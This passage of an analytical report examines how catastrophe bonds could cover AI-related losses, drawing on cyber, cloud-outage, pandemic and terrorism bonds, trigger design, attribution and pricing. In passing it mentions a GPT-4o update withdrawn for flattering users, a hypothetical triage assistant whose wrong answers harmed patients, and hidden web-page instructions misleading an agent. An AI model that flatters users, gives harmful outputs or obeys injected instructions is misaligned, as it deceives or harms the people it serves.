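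The market is also narrow despite its growth. By March 2026 Artemis had listed fourteen cyber bonds, including three for cloud outages. Beazley had sponsored seven of the fourteen, while AXIS and Swiss Re had each sponsored one and not returned. Based on the scheduled terms, about $905 million of cyber bonds should be outstanding in December 2026. Reti and Weil's first AI bonds, at $350 million to $500 million, would equal about two-fifths to just over half of that amount. Beazley returned to the market in November 2026 with a fifth PoleStar bond, seeking at least $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

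Investors in these bonds very likely carry some AI risk already. The PoleStar bonds cover Beazley's losses from major cyber events in general, and an attack that a criminal planned with an AI model would lead to claims on the same policies as any other attack. A fund that holds PoleStar notes and then buys an AI bond could lose money on both from one attack.

### Cloud-outage bonds

Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, has sponsored three bonds against the failure of a large cloud provider. They are the only cyber bonds with a parametric trigger, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026). The first raised $13.75 million in 2024, the second $20 million and the third $35 million.

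The 2026 bond covers outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Parametrix, the firm that estimated the CrowdStrike losses, monitors their services continuously. If a covered service in one of the named regions stays down longer than a set waiting period, the bond pays Hannover Re, regardless of Hannover Re's own losses. The regions fall into three tiers based on how much damage an outage there could cause, and each tier has its own payout formula, as Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026) explains.

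The 2025 bond had a 24-hour waiting period, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2025-1)*. The 2026 bond has a different waiting period, which the parties have not published. They also extended the cover from American regions to some in the European Union.

Investors bought the 2026 notes at 93% of face value, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)*. They receive no yearly spread, but they paid $32.55 million and will get $35 million back in April 2027 if no long outage occurs, a return of 7.5% over about thirteen months.

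In the second half of 2025, each of the three providers had at least one significant outage in an important region, but the bond paid nothing. The Amazon outage that October cost American companies an estimated $500 million or more but lasted only about 15 hours. For clients hoping to recover their losses, these outages show how much damage can occur below a 24-hour threshold. Parametrix treats such outages as evidence that a catastrophic one is possible, and more investors bought the 2026 bond than either earlier one.

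A sponsor could copy this design almost unchanged for an outage at an AI provider. Anyone can send test requests to a model every few seconds and record whether it replies. Parametrix could draw on records of thousands of past cloud outages to set its thresholds, and a similar record for AI services is now accumulating.

The design fails in the more dangerous case, where the model replies promptly but wrongly, as the hospitals' triage assistant did. The Cumulus deals also gave Parametrix a lot of power, because it designed the trigger, modelled the risk and decides whether an outage counts. Investors have accepted this with $35 million at stake and a measurement that outsiders can roughly check. They might not accept it for a larger bond that depended on one firm's judgement of whether a model's answers were harmful.

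### The pandemic bond

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the only ones in the table known to have lost investors money. They were a response to the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, when donors were slow to raise funds. In 2016 the bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to send money to the poorest countries during large outbreaks. Australia, Germany, Japan and the bank's own fund for poor countries contributed to it, according to the World Bank's *Capital at Risk Notes*. The facility provided some of its cover as cash and the rest through insurance.

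For the insurance, the bank sold $320 million of three-year notes in mid-2017 and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. It issued the notes itself, so it needed no SPV. Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above Libor, then the standard interbank interest rate. Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other fevers and paid 11.1 points above Libor.

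A coronavirus outbreak had to meet four main conditions before the bonds would pay in full:

- At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- It had killed at least 2,500 people in the countries that counted towards the trigger.
- At least two of those countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The number of cases was still growing, according to a statistical test.

COVID-19 passed the death threshold in February 2020, but the twelve weeks ran until late March. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide, which checked the conditions, then found that cases in the relevant countries were not growing fast enough. On April 17, AIR confirmed that data up to March 31 met the test. By the end of March, COVID-19 had killed about 40,000 people worldwide.

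The facility received $195.84 million, the maximum payout for a coronavirus. Class B investors lost their entire $95 million, Class A investors lost $37.5 million, a sixth of theirs, and the swaps supplied the other $63 million. The facility divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

Critics had attacked the terms before this. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, and the bonds paid nothing because almost all the deaths were in one country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the conditions made payouts too small and too late, and that donors should have spent the money on preparing health systems. Her case grew stronger when COVID-19 spread for four months before the bonds paid out.

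The bank replied that it had designed the insurance for severe outbreaks that had already crossed borders, and that the facility's cash was for earlier stages. About $60 million of that cash went towards the Congolese outbreak. Defenders also argued that investors would not have bought the notes without conditions that an outsider could check. The finances support the defenders, because donors got more out of the bonds than they put in. Over three years the spreads came to about $75 million, and investors lost $132.5 million.

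The defence accurately describes what the contract promised, but it does not answer the complaint about the bond's purpose. Money to contain an outbreak is most useful in the first weeks, and a bond that requires a twelve-week wait cannot provide it then. The bank abandoned plans for a second round in 2020.

The sponsor of an AI catastrophe bond faces the same choice. A reinsurer that needs money for court awards can wait years for it, so strict conditions would do it little harm. A fund meant to restore a power grid or pay hospitals during an attack could not wait twelve weeks. Each extra condition also makes it more likely that a real disaster will not trigger a payout, as happened with Ebola because of the requirement for deaths in a second country.

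The pandemic trigger counted deaths from a disease, so nobody had to establish who or what had caused the outbreak. That feature is worth keeping for AI-assisted biological attacks. If a bond paid only when AI had helped create the pathogen, payment would have to wait for a criminal investigation, which might never reach an answer.

The financing and modelling are harder to reproduce for AI. Rich governments paid the spreads on behalf of countries that could not afford them, but nobody has offered to pay for AI cover on behalf of potential victims. The modellers also had more than a century of epidemics to work from.

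### Terrorism bonds

British reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after the IRA's bombing campaign of the early 1990s, and in 1993 the industry set up Pool Re, a government-backed mutual, to provide that cover instead. In February 2019 Pool Re sponsored the first catastrophe bond to cover only terrorism. It provided £75 million of protection once an attack had cost Pool Re's members £500 million, according to Insurance Post's *Pool Re launches first terrorism cat bond*. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Julian Enoizi, then Pool Re's chief executive, said the deal would further protect the Treasury and help return terrorism risk to private markets.

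Pool Re replaced the bond in 2022 and again in 2025, when it paid 5.9% for £100 million (Pool Re, 2025). In March 2026 it added a second £100 million alongside the first. This second amount was roughly a third of the $385 million of Rule 144A bonds issued that quarter for risks other than natural catastrophes.

Pool Re's 2026 notes have an expected loss of 2.52% and a spread of 5.5%, a multiple of 2.2, according to Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro*. Beazley's Class C notes pay almost twice the spread, despite a lower expected loss of 2.05%. Investors evidently don't demand a high price just because a loss is deliberate.

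The more likely reason for the difference is that investors can picture the limits of terrorism losses. A bomb destroys buildings within a known radius, and insurers know what those buildings are worth. A cyberattack or a faulty AI model can affect policyholders anywhere. An AI bond that covered a more limited risk, such as damage to a named set of power stations, might therefore be priced closer to Pool Re's.

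Pool Re already covers some events that AI could make more likely. Artemis reports that the reinsurance programme that includes the bonds covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and damage that attackers cause through remote digital interference. In 2026 Pool Re added cover of up to £25 million for business interruption without physical damage. If terrorists used an AI model to sabotage a British chemical plant, bond investors could already be liable for part of the cost.

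The low price also depends on institutions that do not yet exist for AI risks. Pool Re collects premiums from most of the insurers that sell terrorism cover in Britain, and the Treasury certifies whether an attack was terrorism. Bonds are also a small part of Pool Re's protection. In early 2025 it had £2.75 billion of conventional reinsurance and a single £100 million bond, with government support available if losses exceeded both.

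## Choosing the event that triggers payment

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond wants the trigger to fire whenever the sponsor loses money, while investors want to be able to check the trigger without trusting the sponsor. These goals conflict more for AI than for storms, because the AI failures that outsiders can measure most easily, such as outages, are probably not the most harmful ones. A reinsurer would probably do best to base the trigger of its first AI bond on its own losses. An outage trigger is also practical today, but only for a bond that covers outages.

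### Five kinds of trigger

*Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) compares the four main triggers in use. Existing cyber, pandemic and terrorism bonds use three of them: indemnity (the sponsor's own losses), industry loss (all insurers' losses, as compiled by a data firm such as PERILS) and parametric (a measurement of the event). The fourth, modelled loss, pays according to the loss that a computer model calculates from measurements of the event. For AI, Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on the damages a court awards.

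| Trigger | Speed | Match with the sponsor's loss | What the sponsor must disclose | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Slow, because claims take time to settle | Closest | Its policies and claims | Whether the sponsor counted only covered claims |
| Industry loss | Medium | Good if the sponsor's business resembles the whole industry's | Very little | Which losses belong in the total |
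| Modelled loss | Fairly fast | Better than parametric if the model is good | The portfolio that goes into the model | Whether the model is right |
| Parametric | Fastest | Weakest | Almost nothing | Few, if the contract names the measuring instrument |
| Court award | Slowest | Exact for awards, but blind to settlements | Little beyond the court record | Appeals, and which claims count |

Indemnity triggers are the most common, followed by industry-loss triggers. Sponsors prefer indemnity because the payout follows their own losses, but investors then bear the risk that the sponsor will file an inaccurate loss report or sell more policies in the covered region once the bond is in place. Contracts therefore reset the attachment point every year and limit how fast the covered business may grow. Both terms would matter more for AI, since a reinsurer's AI business could double within a year.

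A modelled-loss trigger is the least promising choice for AI. Ery and Koch compare commercial storm models to black boxes, because the firms that own them keep the assumptions secret. With an AI bond, investors would depend on one unproven model both to price the bond and to determine whether they had lost their money.

A court award accurately measures what a developer owes, but many cases end without one. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, so a bond that required a court award would not have paid out. If the bond also covered settlements, the developer could agree to pay too much because investors would bear the loss. The bond's terms could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to pay part of every settlement and a judge or independent reviewer to approve the amount.

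### What a mismatch costs

Basis risk is the risk that the payout does not match the sponsor's actual loss. Jamaica's bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl, but it worked as intended when Hurricane Melissa, the country's most powerful storm, struck in October 2025. It paid its full $150 million by December, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*.

Two storms are too few to show how good a trigger is. An invented AI trigger shows what a sponsor would need to know. Suppose the sponsor suffers a real loss in 2% of years. The trigger fires in 70% of those years, and by mistake in 1% of all other years. Over 10,000 years, the results would be:

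| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss | 140 years | 60 years | 200 years |
| No real loss | 98 years | 9,702 years | 9,800 years |
| Total | 238 years | 9,762 years | 10,000 years |

Over 10,000 years, the trigger fires in 238 (2.38%), and only 140 of those payouts (59%) coincide with a real loss. In 0.6% of years, the sponsor suffers a loss and gets nothing. Years without a loss are 49 times as common as years with one, so a 1% error rate in those years produces 98 false payouts.

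False payouts also make the cover expensive. Suppose the bond is for $100 million, every payout is for the full amount, and investors charge four times their expected loss. A perfect trigger would cost the sponsor $8 million a year and pay out an average of $2 million a year, all of it in years with a loss. The imperfect trigger costs $9.52 million a year and pays out an average of $1.4 million a year in years with a loss, so the sponsor pays $6.80 for each dollar of useful cover instead of $4. The sponsor also keeps the false payouts, which average $0.98 million a year, but pays investors four times that amount for them.

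Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

| Threshold | Fires in years with a loss | Fires in other years | Payouts that meet a real loss | Years with an unpaid loss | Spread at a multiple of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.2% | 84% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Middle | 70% | 1% | 59% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Loose | 90% | 3% | 38% | 0.2% | 19.0% |

A designer can estimate an AI trigger's false-alarm rate by checking how often it would have fired in ordinary years, but can only guess what share of real catastrophes it would catch until some have happened. One partial remedy is to increase the payout in steps as the measurement rises. Ery and Koch cite research on earthquake bonds in which stepped payouts produced less basis risk than all-or-nothing payouts.

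### Four candidate triggers for AI

The table gives a possible contract term for each candidate. The thresholds are invented.

| Candidate | Draft term | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A named provider's model leaves at least 90% of test requests unanswered for 12 hours running | A monitoring firm such as Parametrix |
| Compromised systems | One attack takes over at least 1 million computers within 30 days | Security firms, with a public agency to combine their counts |
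| Certified incident | A named public body declares a severe AI incident | No suitable body appears to exist |
| AI-attributed insured losses | Insurers' losses from one AI failure exceed $5 billion | A firm that collects claims data from insurers |

The outage trigger is closest to existing practice. In August 2026 the insurer AIG launched a parametric cloud-outage product with Parametrix (Willard 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). The same kind of measurement is now used in insurance policies as well as bonds.

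The length of an outage is a crude guide to loss on its own, because more insured firms depend on some providers than on others. A better trigger could follow Ery and Koch's for German windstorms, which combines the strength of the hazard, the value exposed to it and the damage that a given strength does. Both sides can recalculate the result. For AI, suppose half of a reinsurer's covered clients rely on provider A and a tenth on provider B. A 36-hour outage would score 18 at provider A (36 × 0.5) but 3.6 at provider B, so a bond that paid above a score of 10 would pay only for the outage at A. The damage per hour is harder to estimate, because insurers have no record of losses from AI outages like the record of insured storm losses that Ery and Koch could use.

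A reinsurer cannot cause an outage at an AI provider, but a provider that sponsored its own bond could prolong one. With a 12-hour threshold, a provider 11 hours into an outage would gain $100 million by waiting another hour. A provider with no stake in the bond might restore service with a smaller, weaker model, which would answer the test requests and end the measured outage while clients still could not work. The contract should therefore specify which model must answer. It should also say whether a government order counts as an outage. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

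A count of compromised computers is a poor measure of loss. The NotPetya malware infected more than 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion* (2023). Merck claimed over $1.4 billion, or about $35,000 per machine. The CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed 8.5 million machines, so even a total loss of $50 billion would be less than $6,000 per machine. An attack that hit ten companies as hard as NotPetya hit Merck would cause $14 billion of losses but infect only 400,000 machines, so a payment threshold of 1 million machines would not be reached.

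The count would also be hard to verify. NotPetya reached 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and 20,000 in five minutes, so investigators would have to rely on what victims reported afterwards. Companies may understate the damage to protect their reputations. Attackers can inflate the total by taking over cheap devices, such as home cameras, whose owners lose almost nothing.

Official certification would shift the judgement to a public body. CSIS proposes an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and government licences for independent organisations that verify how companies manage AI. It models the database on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report mistakes voluntarily and in confidence. The AI database would be useful for pricing but dangerous as a trigger. If a report could decide who received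 $100 million, company lawyers would want to review it before it was sent, and fewer people would report.

A licensed verifier or regulator could issue the certificate instead. But officials might be slow to declare a disaster at a company their government wanted to promote, and a severe incident might cause little insured damage. Leung and colleagues sketch a government backstop that requires both certification and a minimum total of insured losses, much as American terrorism insurance law does. A bond could use the same two conditions.

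A trigger based on the insurance market's total AI-attributed losses would suit a large reinsurer whose business resembles the whole market. No single company could easily manipulate the total. Reti and Weil point out that this trigger avoids arguments over which developer was at fault, but may weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. A reader of AI Frontiers objected that someone must still define which damage is attributable to AI, and thought the triggers were probably the hard part of the proposal.

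AI exclusions create another problem, because this total may shrink as the evidence that AI caused the harm gets stronger. Suppose a faulty model leads to $8 billion of claims, and insurers with AI exclusions hold 60% of them. If those insurers prove that AI caused the harm, they owe nothing, and the insured loss falls to $3.2 billion. That is below the $5 billion trigger, so the sponsor receives no payment, even if it reinsured policies without exclusions and still has to pay all its claims.

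### Proving that AI caused the loss

In the hospital example, the fault might lie in the foundation model or in the software that the triage assistant's vendor built around it. A bond that covers the failure of a foundation model would pay only if the fault lay in the model.

Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator could tell whether a fault came from the foundation model or from the vendor. They would run the same inputs through the model without the vendor's software, then check the data used to adapt the model, the documents it retrieved and the instructions the vendor gave it. If the model alone makes the same mistake, the fault is probably upstream. If it does not, the vendor's instructions may have contributed to the error, for instance an instruction to keep waiting times short.

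This works only if somebody kept detailed logs. The provider may also have retired that version of the model by the time a claim reaches an investigator. Sometimes the client never had the evidence, as when hidden instructions on a web page mislead an agent and the page later disappears. Trout and colleagues doubt that examining a model's internal workings will settle such questions soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and developers restrict access to their models.

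A bond can avoid part of this inquiry by listing the products it covers and paying all claims that arise from their use, whatever the technical cause. Investors would then bear some losses that were a doctor's fault, and would charge for them, but this would probably cost less than a dispute over how a model works internally. A bond for attacks can base payment on the damage, however the attacker caused it, just as the pandemic bonds counted deaths regardless of where a virus came from. Such a bond is broader, though, because AI is only one possible cause of the damage it covers.

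### Counting one event or many

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts usually consider how close together losses were in time and place. Trout and colleagues note that these tests work poorly for digital failures, which can begin on different days on different continents and still have the same origin.

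In the hospital example, the reinsurer's bond pays $80 million only because the twenty claims count as one event. Suppose twelve hospital groups used one version of the assistant and eight used the next. If an arbitrator treats each version as a separate event, the reinsurer has one loss of $348 million and another of $232 million. Neither reaches the bond's $500 million attachment point, so the bond pays nothing.

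The contract should therefore state what links the claims, such as a single bad dataset behind similar false outputs, an example from Trout and colleagues. It could also set a time limit, as reinsurers do for storms. A few days would be too short for a fault that nobody notices for months, but twelve months might be reasonable. A wider definition lets the sponsor add together more losses to reach the attachment point, so investors will want a narrow one.

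The reinsurer must also match this definition to the underlying policies. According to Trout, policies usually limit the payment for each claim to far less than the policy's overall limit. A software vendor with a limit of $5 million per claim and $25 million overall would want its customers' lawsuits to count as many claims, while the reinsurer would want them to count as one event under its bond. If the wordings differ, the reinsurer could lose on both contracts, with the lawsuits treated as many claims under the policy and as separate events under the bond. A bond that covers the year's total losses, as Chubb's does, avoids most of this problem.

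### State-backed attacks and the Merck dispute

The NotPetya malware entered Merck's network in 2017 through a server in its Ukraine office that ran M.E.Doc, a tax program, according to Appellate Law NJ's *A "Hostile/Warlike" Exclusion in an Insurance Policy Does Not Bar Coverage*. It spread to Merck computers in 64 countries and disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. Merck sought coverage from the 26 insurers behind its property policies.

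The policies covered "all risks" but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or sovereign power. Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reported that most of the insurers reserved the right to refuse payment on that ground. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023) quotes the insurers' consultant, Kroll Cyber Security, as concluding that people working for or on behalf of Russia had "very likely orchestrated" the attack.

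A trial court ruled for Merck. Many insurers settled, but eight were still contesting the case when the appeals court decided it on May 1, 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether or not a government was behind it, so the evidence about Russia made no difference. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) explains that the court read the exclusion narrowly and required more than ill will.

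Insurers responded by proposing new war exclusions, so anyone buying cover today can rely on the ruling only to a limited extent. Under an exclusion written specifically for state-backed cyberattacks, payment would depend on who the attacker was, and an attribution of "very likely" might not be enough proof. AI makes the question more pressing. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude for espionage against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

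The main danger for the sponsor of an indemnity bond is a mismatch between the exclusion in the policies it reinsures and the exclusion in its bond. If the policies use the old wording and the bond uses the new one, the sponsor could have to pay every claim from a state-backed attack and receive nothing from the bond. A parametric bond could pay without anyone identifying the attacker, but investors would then be selling war cover, which most insurers refuse to do. A workable compromise would be to name the governments whose public attribution counts and set a deadline. If none of them had blamed a state within, say, six months, the bond would treat the attack as criminal and pay.

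### Claims that outlast the bond

The appeals court ruled nearly six years after the attack on Merck. A three-year bond sold at the start of 2017 would have matured more than three years before the decision. Merck was claiming for damage to its own business, whereas injured patients would first have to discover that software had contributed to their harm, then sue, win and survive an appeal.

A bond could pay out based on the sponsor's estimate of future claims, but the sponsor would then have a reason to estimate high. Reti and Weil suggest a hybrid trigger for developer-sponsored bonds. When a monitor detects a specified technical failure, the bond's money goes into escrow, and the SPV releases it only after a court confirms liability. Investors cannot take their money back while the case is running, and they do not lose their principal to a false alarm.

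Suppose the middle trigger in the earlier basis-risk example now freezes the money instead of paying it. Suppose also that a court confirms liability in 80% of cases with a real loss and never confirms it without one.

| Over 10,000 years | Trigger pays at once | Trigger freezes, court releases |
|---|---|---|
| Money frozen | – | 238 years |
| Payouts for a real loss | 140 years | 112 years |
| False payouts | 98 years | none |
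| Real losses without a payout | 60 years | 88 years |

The hybrid eliminates false payouts, but the sponsor goes unpaid in 44% of the years with a real loss, up from 30%. More than half of the freezes (126 of 238) end with investors getting their principal back, perhaps years late, and they would want compensation for that delay.

The hybrid can still miss harmful events, which is the main weakness of a parametric trigger. A monitor designed to detect technical failures would probably have missed the triage assistant's errors, and the money would have gone back to investors before the patients sued. Even when the money is frozen in time, victims wait as long as they would under a pure court-award trigger. A better version would release a small part immediately, perhaps 20%, for urgent costs such as restoring systems, and hold the rest until the court rules. It should also pay out on settlements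 approved by a judge, because otherwise a developer that settled quickly would lose its cover.

This design makes sense for a developer that fears large court awards. It is less useful to a reinsurer, whose losses depend on what hospitals and other clients owe, because a court may never rule on the developer's liability.

### Whether a missing trigger explains the missing bond

Leung and colleagues argue that AI catastrophe bonds have not formed because the market has no accepted parametric trigger. A hurricane comes from outside the insurance system, and its damage rises with wind speed. A foundation model failure involves no such outside event and has no obvious scale of severity. The measurable signs are an outage, a rollback to an earlier version or the provider's own incident report, and these may not correspond to insured losses. They expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six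 possible structures to appear, before only a government backstop.

The worry about basis risk is justified. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025 would have set off a rollback trigger, although there was no known insured loss on the scale of a catastrophe. The triage assistant harmed patients in twenty hospital groups without an outage or a rollback, so a trigger based on either event would not have paid.

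But the cloud-outage bonds contradict the broader claim. A cloud failure also starts inside a technology company, without a storm or earthquake, and investors have three times accepted hours of downtime as the measure of severity. Hannover Re could accept the basis risk because the bond was a small addition to its other protection. Parametrix (2024) described the first bond as "incremental" cover for a large cyber reinsurance portfolio. Artemis noted that Hannover Re also had a $100 million arrangement under which the investor Stone Ridge took a share of its cyber business. A sponsor with similar protection could now use an outage trigger for an AI bond of similar size.

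A catastrophe bond does not need a parametric trigger either. Apart from the cloud-outage deals, cyber bonds pay according to insurance losses, so the lack of a parametric trigger cannot be the whole reason that no AI bond exists. A more important reason is that no large book of AI policies exists whose losses a bond could cover. Leung and colleagues come close to this view when they write that such structures first need more incident data and loss experience.

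Their explanation is more convincing for sponsors that have no insurance claims, such as a public fund that needs money during an attack. These sponsors cannot use an indemnity trigger, and a court is too slow. Leung and colleagues propose that reinsurers and brokers study possible AI triggers together, as the Lloyd's market did for silent cyber risk in 2019 and 2020. The study could begin by checking each trigger against past incidents, including those in which the model kept running but gave wrong answers.

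## Pricing the bond without a loss history

Without a record of AI catastrophes, investors would have to price an AI bond from models, tests and opinion. For a bond with an expected loss of 2%, a spread of about 10% to 14% is a reasonable guess. At most a fifth of that spread would cover expected losses, and the rest would compensate investors for uncertainty and for tying up their money.

### From scenarios to a spread

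The reinsurer in the hospital example wants a $100 million bond to cover its losses between $500 million and $600 million. Its modellers list the AI failures that could cause it losses, then estimate each one's annual probability and cost. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Reinsurer's loss | Principal lost | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage at one provider | 4.0% | $300 million | 0% | 0% |
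| Faulty model used by many hospitals | 1.5% | $580 million | 80% | 1.2% |
| AI-assisted attack on hospital software | 0.8% | $700 million | 100% | 0.8% |

Only the last two scenarios reach the $500 million attachment point, so the probability of attachment is about 2.3%. The expected loss is lower, because the faulty model would cost investors only 80% of their principal:

expected loss = sum of (probability × share of principal lost) = 1.2% + 0.8% = 2.0%

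Investors then add two charges:

spread = expected loss + uncertainty charge + cost of capital

The uncertainty charge covers the chance that the estimate is wrong. The cost of capital is the extra return investors would want even if they trusted the estimate, because they cannot use the $100 million for anything else while it sits in the trust account. Trout and colleagues attribute the high price of bond cover to this full collateral.

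Recent deals show the size of these charges for familiar risks. Bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63%, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). That was 3.74 percentage points above their expected loss, and the average multiple was 2.29. Nearly all of these bonds covered natural catastrophes, which modellers understand fairly well, so most of the 3.74 points is probably cost of capital.

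Multiples are a poor way to compare bonds with different expected losses. In the same quarter, one class of Hestia Re's hurricane notes paid 26% for an expected loss of 13.09%, a multiple of 2, while some notes with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10. A bond that is unlikely to lose money ties up as much money as a risky one. If investors charged 3.74 points on top of expected loss, a bond with an expected loss of 0.2% would have a multiple of almost 20 without being overpriced.

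A sponsor should therefore compare an AI bond with others of similar expected loss. If its expected loss were 2%, there would be many bonds to compare it with, since *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) reported that recent issuance has concentrated between 1% and 3%.

The price also depends on how much money investors have to place. In the second quarter of 2023, the average multiple was 4.82. A bond with a 2% expected loss and an average multiple would have paid 9.6% then and 4.6% in 2026. Spreads kept falling in October and reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). AM Best (2026) estimates in *Best's Market Segment Report* that the supply of reinsurance capital exceeded demand by more than 25%. This is a good time to sell a new kind of bond, but a renewal at the 2023 multiple would cost about twice as much.

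### How little a clean record proves

It is tempting to argue that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and so must be fairly safe. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is a constant p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
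|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |

If a three-year bond matured without a loss, that record alone would not rule out a yearly risk of 60%. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower have to come from other evidence. Ruling out a yearly risk above the reinsurer's 2% estimate would take 149 years without a loss.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. That is hard to believe of a technology that changes every few months, so past years are weak evidence about new models. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.5% and doubles each year. The first three years have a 97% chance of passing without an event. Over the next three years the risk is 4%, 8% and 16%, so an investor who bought a three-year bond because of the clean record would have a 26% chance of a loss. The risk could also fall, if defenders gain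 more from AI than attackers do.

### Substitutes for a loss history

| Substitute | What it supplies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and exposure models | The size of a loss and who would bear it | The probabilities are still guesses |
| Structured expert judgement | A probability where no data exist | Experts can share the same mistake |
| Forecasting | Probabilities from people with a track record | Catastrophes are too rare to test the forecasters |
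| Model evaluations | How often and how badly one system fails | Tests may not resemble real use |
| Incident reports | Counts of small failures and near misses | They rarely give costs or show how heavily people used the system |

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes how an insurer could build a scenario model. The insurer would record what each client's AI systems have permission to do, check the controls on them, and list possible failures. It would then estimate costs from claims in similar lines, such as cyber and professional liability, and map which clients depend on the same providers. In this scheme, permissions matter more than a client's revenue. An agent that can make payments is riskier than a drafting assistant, even if both run on the same model.

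Zhu points out that cyber insurers relied on such methods before they had long claims histories. The methods would work reasonably well for estimating the losses in the reinsurer's scenario table but would help little with the probabilities.

The same is true of an exercise that Carpenter and colleagues want to copy from American terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury has required all but small insurers to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one scenario about nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

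An AI version would help a bond's designer see how much of the loss from one failure insurers would bear. But it would cover only one scenario a year. The Treasury also receives the results in aggregate, so investors could not use them to check a particular sponsor's figures.

### Asking experts for a probability

Structured expert judgement means asking many experts the same precise question separately and combining their answers by a fixed rule. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, designed such a survey for a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. A bond's modeller could use the same survey.

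The difficulty is rewarding good answers when no catastrophe may ever occur to show who was right. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of the score is

information score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share whom the experts predicted would give it)

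Suppose experts are asked whether a defined AI catastrophe has more than a 1% chance of happening next year. On average, they predict that 15% will say yes and 85% will say no, but 30% say yes and 70% say no. Each yes scores log(30/15), or 0.69, and each no scores log(70/85), or −0.19. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted, so a minority view can win.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly then gives the best expected score, provided most others are honest too.

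Trout would include developers in the survey because they know most about their own systems, even though they have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, Trout would survey far more independent experts than developers, and would either pay very large rewards or ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. The survey would be repeated about once a year, with fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. Trout would also bar participants from polling experts themselves just before the survey, since they could then copy the results.

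Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Its larger weakness for pricing is that it rewards honest answers even when they are wrong. If the experts have all read the same few papers, they may sincerely agree on a figure that is off by a factor of ten, and the scoring will not reveal the error.

### Forecasts, including the bond's own price

Forecasters are scored against what happens, so their record is more informative than a survey. But rare events provide few outcomes to score. Suppose one forecaster puts a 2% yearly chance on each of 100 unrelated disasters, and another puts 0.2% on each. The chance of at least one disaster within the year is 87% if the first forecaster is right and 18% if the second is. Even a hundred questions may not show which forecaster to trust, and nobody can write a hundred unrelated questions about AI catastrophes.

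It is more practical to ask forecasters about smaller events, such as whether a major AI provider will have a 12-hour outage next year or whether an AI-assisted attack will shut down a hospital. These forecasts could be scored within months. A modeller would still have to estimate how often such an event grows into a $500 million loss, and the forecasters' track record would not show whether that estimate is accurate.

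Some people hope to use the bond market to forecast the risk. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, because the product is complicated and developers know far more than investors do.

The doubts are justified. A spread of 10% would imply an expected loss of 4.4% at the average multiple for the second quarter of 2026, but only 1.2% at 8.5, the highest multiple in Beazley's latest completed cyber bond. A failed sale would be even harder to interpret, since investors might have disliked the trigger or lacked the staff to study an unfamiliar risk.

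### Tests as a stand-in for claims

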